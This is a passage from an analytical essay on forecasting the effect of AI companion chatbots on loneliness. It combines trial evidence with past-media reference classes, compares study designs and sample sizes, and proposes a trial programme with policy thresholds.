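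Unlike a film, an AI companion can make someone feel heard, but it doesn't need anything in return. In the trial with new students, the chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners, yet students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person, according to UBC News. Students with human partners were also the most likely to keep texting after the study. If caring for someone else helps relieve loneliness, the early benefit of a companion may not last. Kirk and colleagues suggest that AI designed for immediate appeal could create growing demand without providing the benefits of a human relationship.

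Most users still prefer talking with people. In a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), 59% of companion users said they would rather talk with friends or family, 27% valued both equally and 11% preferred the AI.

AI companions should cause less fear of missing out and fewer comparisons with peers than social media does, which suggests they are less harmful. But companions also change quickly, and this could make them more or less harmful. A new model could be better company or merely harder to stop using, and a trial of the old one cannot show which.

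Early adopters could bias a forecast in either direction. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites research showing that effects vary with age, attachment style and patterns of use. If companions help lonely people most, the average benefit will shrink as less lonely people take them up. The French trial partly avoids this problem because it assigned conversations to ordinary adults, who are more like future users than current ones. For the same reason, it is a poorer guide to the effects on current users. Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, stress that an unbiased answer needs both a sound comparison and the right population.

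### Combining the reference class with a trial

Suppose the forecaster starts with the reference class above, centred on 0 with an SD of 0.10, and then sees a four-week trial. Fréget and colleagues planned for 4,000 people per group at the end of theirs, which gives a standard error of 0.022 SD. The usual way to combine two sources is to weight each by its precision, which is one divided by its squared uncertainty. The trial's weight is

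0.10² ÷ (0.10² + 0.022²) = 0.95.

Past media get the other 5% of the weight. The French abstract gives no effect size, so this example assumes an increase in loneliness of 0.04 SD. Including past media lowers the estimate by only 0.002 SD, to 0.95 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.038 SD, with an uncertainty of 0.022.

Evidence from past media matters more when the trial is small or flawed. With 100 people per group, as in the student trial, the standard error is 0.14 and it gets two-thirds of the weight. Dropout or participants' expectations could also bias a large trial. If such biases have a standard deviation of 0.05, the large trial's weight falls from 95% to 77%.

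### From four weeks to several years

The effect after several years may differ from the effect after four weeks. Call the difference drift, and assume that it is centred on 0 with an SD of 0.15. The uncertainty of the long-run forecast is then

√(0.022² + 0.15²) = 0.152 SD.

Drift accounts for 98% of the variance. Without the trial, the uncertainty would be √(0.10² + 0.15²) = 0.180 SD, so a trial with 8,000 people reduces it by only about a sixth. Even an infinitely large four-week trial could not bring it below 0.15 SD.

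Past media can still help estimate drift, because researchers followed some of them for years. In the HomeNet families, the link between internet use and depression reversed within three years. At American colleges, the estimated harm from Facebook grew over the first few semesters. These results moved in opposite directions, which is a reason to centre drift on 0. Neither provides an SD for drift, so the figure of 0.15 is a judgement. It is about the distance between the PS5 and Facebook estimates.

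The conclusion depends heavily on that judgement.

| Assumed SD of drift | Uncertainty of the forecast | Chance that use increases loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.022 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 0.055 | 76% |
| 0.15 | 0.152 | 60% |
| 0.30 | 0.301 | 55% |

Someone who expects little drift can be fairly confident, from the trial alone, that AI companions cause harm. But with an SD of 0.15, the 95% range runs from 0.26 SD less lonely to 0.34 SD lonelier.

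The trial by Zhao and colleagues found a larger effect on long-standing account holders, which is a reason to expect drift towards harm, although the time people spent on AI each day made no difference. The gap in daily social interactions between the two groups also widened by about 0.014 SD a day. But account age was not randomly assigned, and the gap cannot keep widening at that rate for long, because it would reach an impossible 5 SD within a year.

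### From users to the population

If companions affect only their users, the population effect is the share of people who use them multiplied by the average effect on a user. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked 339 experts to forecast the share of American adults who will say they use AI at least daily for companionship, emotional support, social interaction or simulated relationships. The share was 6% at the time, and the median forecast was 15% by 2030 and 30% by 2040. The public expected 20% by 2040, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

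Daily use roughly matches what the French trial assigned. With 15% of adults using AI this way and an effect of 0.038 SD on each, the population would be

0.15 × 0.038 = 0.006 SD

lonelier than if nobody did. Using the long-run range instead gives anything from 0.04 SD less lonely to 0.05 SD lonelier. Adoption is uncertain too. A quarter of the experts expected more than 40% of adults to be daily users by 2040.

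Multiplying the effect per user by the adoption rate fails when there is interference, meaning that one person's use affects other people. If every 10 percentage points of adoption made everyone 0.01 SD lonelier, 15% adoption would add 0.015 SD, for a total of 0.021 SD, more than three times the original figure. Interference could also change the sign. If a companion made each user 0.05 SD less lonely, the population effect would be −0.0075 + 0.015 = +0.0075 SD, so average loneliness would rise slightly even though the product helped its users.

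### How far to trust the analogy

The best argument for using past media is that some have been around long enough to show how effects change over the years, while a four-week trial cannot show what happens in the fourth year. People also use companions on the same phones and in the same evenings as earlier media, so time spent with them still leaves less time for other activities. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes companions as combining many features of social media, games and personal devices. A forecaster who ignores the record of earlier media has to guess by intuition how effects will change, and may be swayed by the latest trial.

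The same paper also raises the main objection, that companions add a new degree of intimacy and personalisation. If the important mechanism is a relationship with something that talks back, no earlier medium had it, and the comparison comes close to Pearl and Bareinboim's extreme case. Forecasters also have too much freedom in choosing the reference class. They can pick Facebook if they expect harm or the Switch if they expect benefit. Flyvbjerg's method relies on the actual outcomes of past projects, but the effects of past media are disputed estimates.

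The objection is convincing against using past media to predict the sign and size of the effect. It is weaker against using them to judge uncertainty, because a product with new mechanisms should widen the forecast range, and the HomeNet reversal is already a reason not to make that range narrow. Past media therefore justify modest confidence about the long run, but they are not a reason to expect companions to be harmless.

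### A forecast that can be scored

A useful forecast specifies the outcome, the date, the evidence that will settle it, and what its percentages mean. In the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, a reader objected that the report presented experts' answers as probabilities, when the experts had been asked what share of their panel would choose each scenario for AI progress. An expert who answered 30% could be almost certain of that share or only barely believe it.

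The assumptions above lead to three forecasts. The percentages in the first two are probabilities, and positive effects mean more loneliness.

1. **Four weeks.** The next pre-registered trial to compare daily personal conversations with AI against life as usual, with at least 4,000 adults per group and results by the end of 2028, has a 74% chance of finding a positive effect on the UCLA-3 loneliness scale. There is an 80% chance that its estimate will be between −0.04 and +0.11 SD. This allows for the new trial's own sampling error and adds an SD of 0.05 for differences between countries and products.
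2. **Two years or more.** The first study to estimate the effect of at least two years of daily companion use from random or as-good-as-random variation, with a standard error of at most 0.05 SD and results by the end of 2031, has a 59% chance of finding a positive effect on loneliness. There is an 80% chance that its estimate will be between −0.17 and +0.24 SD.
3. **Adoption.** In a representative survey in 2030 that uses the expert panel's definition, the share of American adults who use AI this way daily is as likely to be above 15% as below it.

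If no study meets the conditions by the deadline, that forecast goes unscored. Otherwise, the Brier score grades the forecast by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. The first forecast would score (1 − 0.74)² = 0.07 if the effect is positive and 0.74² = 0.55 if it is not, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. On the second forecast, a critic who is 90% sure that years of companion use make people lonelier would score 0.01 or 0.81, compared with 0.17 or 0.35 for the forecast given here.

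## Choosing a design that can report in time

The two-year forecast is so wide because nobody has randomly assigned people to use a companion, or to go without one, for more than a few weeks. A longer study could narrow it, but the results will help lawmakers only if they arrive before the vote.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty in 1980. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what needs changing. By the time its effects are clear, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. *Done is better than perfect* quotes Mark Carney, then Governor of the Bank of England, who complained in 2019 that standards for social media were arriving only after billions of people had adopted it. The paper contrasts this with his demand that rules for new payment systems come before launch.

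Orben and Matias (2025), in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, suggest a way to act sooner. According to the University of Cambridge, they want policymakers to agree on a threshold of "minimum viable evidence". Once early findings pass it, policymakers would start testing remedies while research on the harm continues. The threshold would be lower if a company obstructs independent research and hides its own safety tests.

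Testing a remedy can also reveal the harm. If a randomly chosen half of users lose access to their companion after midnight and become less lonely than the other half, researchers learn that the limit works and that late-night chats were doing damage. Early evidence is often wrong, as it was for the HomeNet families, so acting on it could take away something useful. That risk is a good reason to avoid a permanent ban, but a weak reason to avoid an eight-week test that anyone can reverse.

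### What counts as early enough

A study's deadline depends on the decision it is meant to inform. Suppose a legislature will vote in March 2028 and wants to know the effect of using an AI companion for six months. If recruitment takes three months and analysis takes four, the study needs 13 months and must start by February 2027. A study of two years of use would need 31 months, so it would have had to start by August 2025. The legislature could still use the longer study by writing a 2030 review date into the law.

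Researchers also need people who do not yet use AI. Zhao and colleagues point out that experiments on new users will become harder as such people become rarer, which leaves only experiments that take AI away.

Results from natural experiments on earlier media mostly came too late. The Norwegian broadband data ended in 2008, but the study that used them to examine sex crime didn't appear in a journal until 2013. Facebook spread through American colleges between 2004 and 2006, but economists didn't publish their study of its effect on students' mental health until 2022. By contrast, Fréget and colleagues registered their French trial on 3 January 2026, ran it in January and February, and had a working paper out by 6 August.

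This comparison overstates the trial's speed advantage, because a working paper comes out sooner than a journal article. The Norwegian economists had a working paper in 2011, three years after their data ended. Trials can also be slow. The experiment that paid people to leave Facebook and Instagram in 2020 produced a working paper in 2025 and a journal article in 2026. The college survey data ended in 2008, so most of the 16-year wait for the Facebook result had little to do with the design. A trial's real advantage is that researchers choose when it starts, whereas they have to wait for an event to run a natural experiment.

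### How many people each design needs

The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (2.8 ÷ effect)²,

where the effect is the average difference between the groups in SDs. Suppose using a companion makes each user 0.10 SD lonelier. If two sets of regions differ in use by 5 percentage points, their average loneliness differs by 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 SD, and a study needs

2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.005)² = 627,200 people per group.

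If researchers instead encourage a random half of participants and raise use by 50 percentage points, the difference between groups is 0.05 SD and they need 6,272 participants per group. Making the increase in use ten times as large cuts the required sample by a factor of 100.

The regional figure is also too optimistic, because people in the same region share an economy and a school system, and their loneliness tends to rise and fall together. If only a thousandth of the variation in how people's loneliness changes lies between regions, the study needs at least 0.001 × 627,200 = 627 regions in each group, however many residents it surveys, and the United States has only 50 states.

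Randomly assigning whole schools creates the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose researchers survey 100 pupils in each school, and 2% of the variation in loneliness is between schools. The required sample then grows by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98, from 6,272 pupils per group to about 18,700, or 187 schools per group.

In long trials, some participants drop out and others stop using the product. In the Character.AI panel that Zhang and colleagues followed, only 37% of users answered again after a year, and about a quarter of those had stopped using chatbots. If a quarter of the people who started because of an encouragement also stopped, a first stage of 50 percentage points would shrink to 37.5, and the trial would need 11,150 people per group instead of 6,272. If only 37% answered, it would have to start with about 30,000 per group.

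### Ranking the designs

The table ranks seven designs for a lawmaker who must decide within about two years. The times are rough judgements based on the lags above.

| Design | Credibility | First result | Main cost | Effect it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Encouragement trial with long follow-up | High | 7–12 months | Paying thousands of participants | Starting to use a companion |
| 2. Paid abstention | High | 6 months | Weekly payments | Stopping |
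| 3. Random delay of a feature by a company | High, if outsiders control the analysis | 3–6 months | Little money, but the company must agree | Having one feature |
| 4. Lottery for subscriptions | High, with a record of every draw | 6–12 months | Free subscriptions | Access, for people who want it |
| 5. Randomisation by school or friendship group | High | 1–2 years | About three times the sample | Use by a whole group, including effects on friends |
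| 6. Staggered laws | Medium | 2–5 years | Very large surveys | A rule as people obey it |
| 7. Regional panels | Low | 2–5 years | Too few regions | Whatever else changed with use |

The encouragement design comes first because it answers the question most lawmakers are asking and researchers can keep surveying the same people for years. Its main weakness is that the effect of the encouragement may fade.

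Paid abstention is fast but gets expensive if it lasts. Zhao and colleagues paid each participant $22.25 for the surveys, plus $80 for two weeks without AI or $5.71 for one day. If a payment like this changed use by 80 points, a study of a 0.10 SD effect would need 2,450 people per group and cost up to

2,450 × (102.25 + 27.96) = $319,000

in payments. At $40 a week, keeping 2,450 people off AI for a year would cost $5.1 million. The design also selects its participants heavily. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users, of whom 1,250 met all the conditions, including a willingness to give up AI for $40 a week, and 625 took part.

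Companies could do the third kind of study almost immediately. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, usually lasting between three days and three months, and that at least seven platforms have run some single-feature tests for longer. A company about to improve its companion's memory could withhold the improvement from a random 1% of adult accounts for six months and send both groups a loneliness survey. If it had 20 million adult accounts, 200,000 would go without the improvement, and a response rate of only 3% would give 6,000 answers from that group. Delaying a feature ranks below the other two designs because it can't show whether having a companion is better than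 having none.

Lotteries rank fourth because losers can easily open a different chatbot. Trials that assign whole schools or friendship groups are the only ones that can measure harm to people who don't use companions, and they would rank first if that harm turned out to be large. Trials of scattered individuals call for caution because they miss this harm. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, note that reviews tend to prioritize trials over observational studies and then conclude that worries about social media are overstated.

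Staggered laws are still worth studying because they will take effect whether or not anyone runs a trial. Regional panels are useful mainly for tracking adoption.

### Using early measures to predict later ones

A trial that must report within a year cannot measure loneliness after five years. Researchers can instead measure several early outcomes, called surrogates, and use other data to estimate how these relate to later loneliness. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines the surrogates into a single prediction of the later outcome.

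The method combines a trial, which shows how the treatment changes the surrogates, with a separate panel, which shows how the surrogates predict the long-term outcome. The panel doesn't need to record who got the treatment. In the simplest case, researchers multiply the treatment's effect on each surrogate by that surrogate's weight in predicting the outcome, then add up the results.

Suppose that after three months an encouragement trial finds that companions raise loneliness by 0.04 SD and reduce time with other people by 0.10 SD. In a panel that followed people for two years, each SD of loneliness at three months predicts 0.5 SD more loneliness at the end, and each SD of time with others predicts 0.2 SD less. The predicted effect after two years is

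0.5 × 0.04 + (−0.2) × (−0.10) = 0.04 SD.

Half of the prediction comes from lost company, which a study that looked only at early loneliness would have left out.

The prediction is correct under three assumptions.

- **Unconfoundedness.** Treatment in the trial is as good as random, at least among people with the same measured characteristics.
- **Surrogacy.** Once researchers know someone's surrogates and starting characteristics, knowing whether the person got the treatment adds nothing to the prediction of the long-term outcome.
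- **Comparability.** The surrogates predict the outcome in the same way in the panel as they would in the trial.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on nine years of data from a job training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them from its first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare records. They used three other sites to learn how early results relate to later ones. The prediction came close to the true long-run effect, and for average employment its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate.

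The surrogacy assumption is much harder to believe for AI companions. Suppose years of talking to an agreeable chatbot also make people worse at handling disagreements, which adds 0.06 SD of loneliness after two years but changes neither surrogate at three months. The true effect would be 0.10 SD, but the index would still give 0.04. Nobody could detect the error from the two datasets, because Athey and colleagues prove that their assumptions together have no testable implications without further data.

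A surrogate can also stop predicting the outcome it used to predict. Athey and colleagues give the example of clicks on an advertisement, which predict purchases when the advertisement is informative but not when it is clickbait. Feeling understood may have the same problem. People in a 2019 panel who felt understood probably had close friends who would still be there two years later, whereas someone who feels understood by a chatbot may have nobody. Measuring several surrogates, including some that a chatbot cannot supply, such as dinners with other people, reduces this error but does not remove it.

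Another difficulty is that people may keep using a companion after the three-month survey, and the surrogates cannot reflect the effects of the next 21 months of conversations. At best, an index based on three months of use predicts the lasting effect of those three months. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) raises this problem for company experiments in general, and Sigerson and colleagues list it as unsolved.

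Companies have some evidence on how much this matters in practice. In 95% of tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months, according to Sigerson and colleagues. Most of the workshop's participants thought that effects rarely change sign over time. But the exceptions they listed include changes to the quality of content, which is the closest match to a flattering chatbot. When Facebook removed some of its filters against clickbait for a random group of users, the group was more active after a month and less active after two years.

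These tests measured product use rather than loneliness, and two months is still short. Sigerson and colleagues also warn that predictions from observational panels can have intervals that are too narrow, and they conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment. The surrogate index is therefore best used for a provisional answer while a trial continues, since the later surveys will show how far off it was.

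### Getting the data

Researchers need company records mainly to measure the first stage, because people misremember how much they use their phones. Access to these records has been getting worse. X ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A British taskforce that studied access for a year concluded that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

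The European Union has gone furthest in requiring companies to give researchers access to data. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act (DSA) covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request non-public data to study systemic risks, including harm to minors and to mental wellbeing. Article 40(12) covers data that is already public, which is little help in studying private conversations.

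On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, with the extra duties applying by January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, are unsure how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. It is based on ChatGPT's search function, but companionship happens in ordinary chat. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. Replika had 2.5 million active users worldwide in 2023, far below the threshold for designation.

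The process is also slow. The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and was rejected on 19 February 2026 for failing five of seven criteria. By 19 May, regulators had 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

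Accounts from September conflict on whether any researchers have vetted access yet. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using it to study Google. Twelve days later Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reported that Katrin Weller, of the German research institute GESIS, had said in a conference talk that no Article 40(4) application had yet been approved. AlgorithmWatch may have applied but not yet received any data. Either way, a study that must report by 2028 should not depend on vetted access.

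Applying is still worthwhile, and the most valuable data to request may be the results of experiments that companies have already run. Bruns reports that researchers asked for such data while the EU was drafting the rules. A company that has randomly varied its chatbot's warmth or memory already has the comparison groups, so researchers would need only the outcomes.

In the meantime, participants can supply their own records. In the follow-up survey by Zhao and colleagues, 326 of 442 people (74%) agreed to share data on how often and how long they had used ChatGPT. In the Character.AI survey described at the start, only 21% shared their chat histories. The two groups differed in other ways, but people are probably much more willing to reveal how long they talked than what they said. The first stage requires only data on how long they talked.

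### Ethics and company incentives

The French trial found harm, so researchers who now encourage people to use companions must tell participants about it. They should also exclude anyone at risk of suicide and appoint an independent board that can stop the payments. Encouraging children to use companions would be hard to justify, but researchers can study them using the age-18 comparison or by randomising protections, such as different time limits. Some users who are paid to stop will grieve, so participants should be able to return to their companion at any time and keep their history.

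Even a large trial can miss rare, severe harms. If companions caused one suicide attempt for every 10,000 users, a trial with 6,272 users would have a 53% chance of including no cases. Orben and Matias propose public registries of harms, similar to those for vehicle crashes. A registry could identify such cases but not show how common they are, because reports rise after news stories and nobody records the users who came to no harm.

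Companies know more about their products than anyone else and have reasons not to look for harm. Orben and Matias argue that technology firms leave safety research to poorly funded outsiders, then cite the lack of evidence when governments propose rules. Some executives have allegedly refused to fund safety research until they saw causal evidence, which they also declined to fund. Requiring less evidence to regulate companies that obstruct research would give them a reason to stop. Companies that cooperate can still publish only the flattering results. Those that study AI companions should therefore give outside academics the final say, as Meta did in 2020, and publish a study plan before the first results.

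### A programme that could report by January 2028

The following programme combines the two best designs in the ranking. It would start with a baseline panel of 23,100 adults in one country, surveyed in April and May 2027. The panel would include 18,900 people who do not use AI for companionship or emotional support and 4,200 who do. About one in ten American adults uses chatbots for emotional support or advice, so finding 4,200 users in the United States would mean screening at least 42,000 people.

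In June, researchers would randomly assign the non-users to three groups of 6,300.

- The companion group gets a free subscription to a companion of each person's choice and $5 for every week in which they talk to it on at least five days.
- The diary group gets $5 for every week in which they write about their lives on at least five days, which separates the effect of reflection from that of AI.
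- The third group carries on as usual.

Paying the first two groups would cost at most $3.3 million over a year. The existing users would form two groups of 2,100, one paid to stop for four weeks and the other paid to stop for one day.

These sample sizes are set to detect an effect of 0.10 SD per person whose use changes. If encouragement raises use by 50 percentage points, the trial needs 6,272 people per group before any adjustment. Adjusting for starting loneliness, with a correlation of 0.6 between the two surveys, reduces this to 6,272 × (1 − 0.6²) = 4,014. If 65% of people answer after a year, each group must start with 6,175. Keeping 65% would require paying participants well for each survey. If only 37% stayed, as in the Character.AI panel, the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect would rise to 0.13 SD.

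The main outcome would be the score on the UCLA-3 loneliness scale after 12 months. Other outcomes would be life satisfaction, dinners eaten alone, time with other people, and separations among those who had a partner at the start. Participants would share their usage records and note which version of a product they used. Each would also name two friends, and researchers would ask those friends how often they had met the participant that month. The friends' answers would provide a check on the self-reports and a first indication of whether companion users withdraw from their friends.

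| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | Publish the analysis plan and the action thresholds |
| April–May 2027 | Baseline survey |
| June 2027 | Random assignment |
| July 2027 | Four-week survey; end of paid abstention |
| September 2027 | Twelve-week survey |
| January 2028 | Publish early results and a surrogate-index forecast for two years |
| June 2028 | Twelve-month survey; end of weekly payments |
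| October 2028 | Publish the main result |
| June 2029 | Two-year survey, to check the forecast |

Zhao and colleagues took about four months to get from survey to publication. January 2028 is also when most American state legislatures begin their sessions.

A panel of users, parents and other members of the public should set the thresholds before anyone sees a result, because statistics can't determine how much loneliness justifies a law. The thresholds in the table are a starting point. All intervals are 95% intervals for the effect on each person whose use changed, and positive numbers mean more loneliness.

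| Result after 12 months | Action |
|---|---|
| Whole interval above 0.05 SD | Draft limits on companion use and test them in randomised trials before making them permanent |
| Whole interval above zero, but part of it below 0.05 SD | Require companies to test safer designs, with outside analysis |
| Interval includes zero and stays within ±0.10 SD | No general limit for adults on grounds of loneliness |
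| Interval includes zero and goes beyond ±0.10 SD | No conclusion; extend the trial |
| Whole interval below zero | Fund trials of companions for lonely people |

With 65% of people still answering, the interval would extend about 0.07 SD on either side of the estimate. If companions had no effect, the trial's result would have about a 62% chance of falling in the third row. If they raised loneliness by 0.10 SD, the result would have about an 80% chance of falling in the first or second row, but only a 29% chance of falling in the first. The first row could use a lower threshold, such as zero instead of 0.05 SD, for a company that refused to share usage data. The independent board would also apply the first row to the 12-week results, and stop the weekly payments if the whole interval were already above 0.05 SD.

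The paid abstention results would determine how to introduce any limit. If people who stopped were less lonely after four weeks, a limit could take effect for everyone on the same date. If they were lonelier, lawmakers should apply it to new users first and give existing users a gradual reduction, a copy of their conversations and someone to call.
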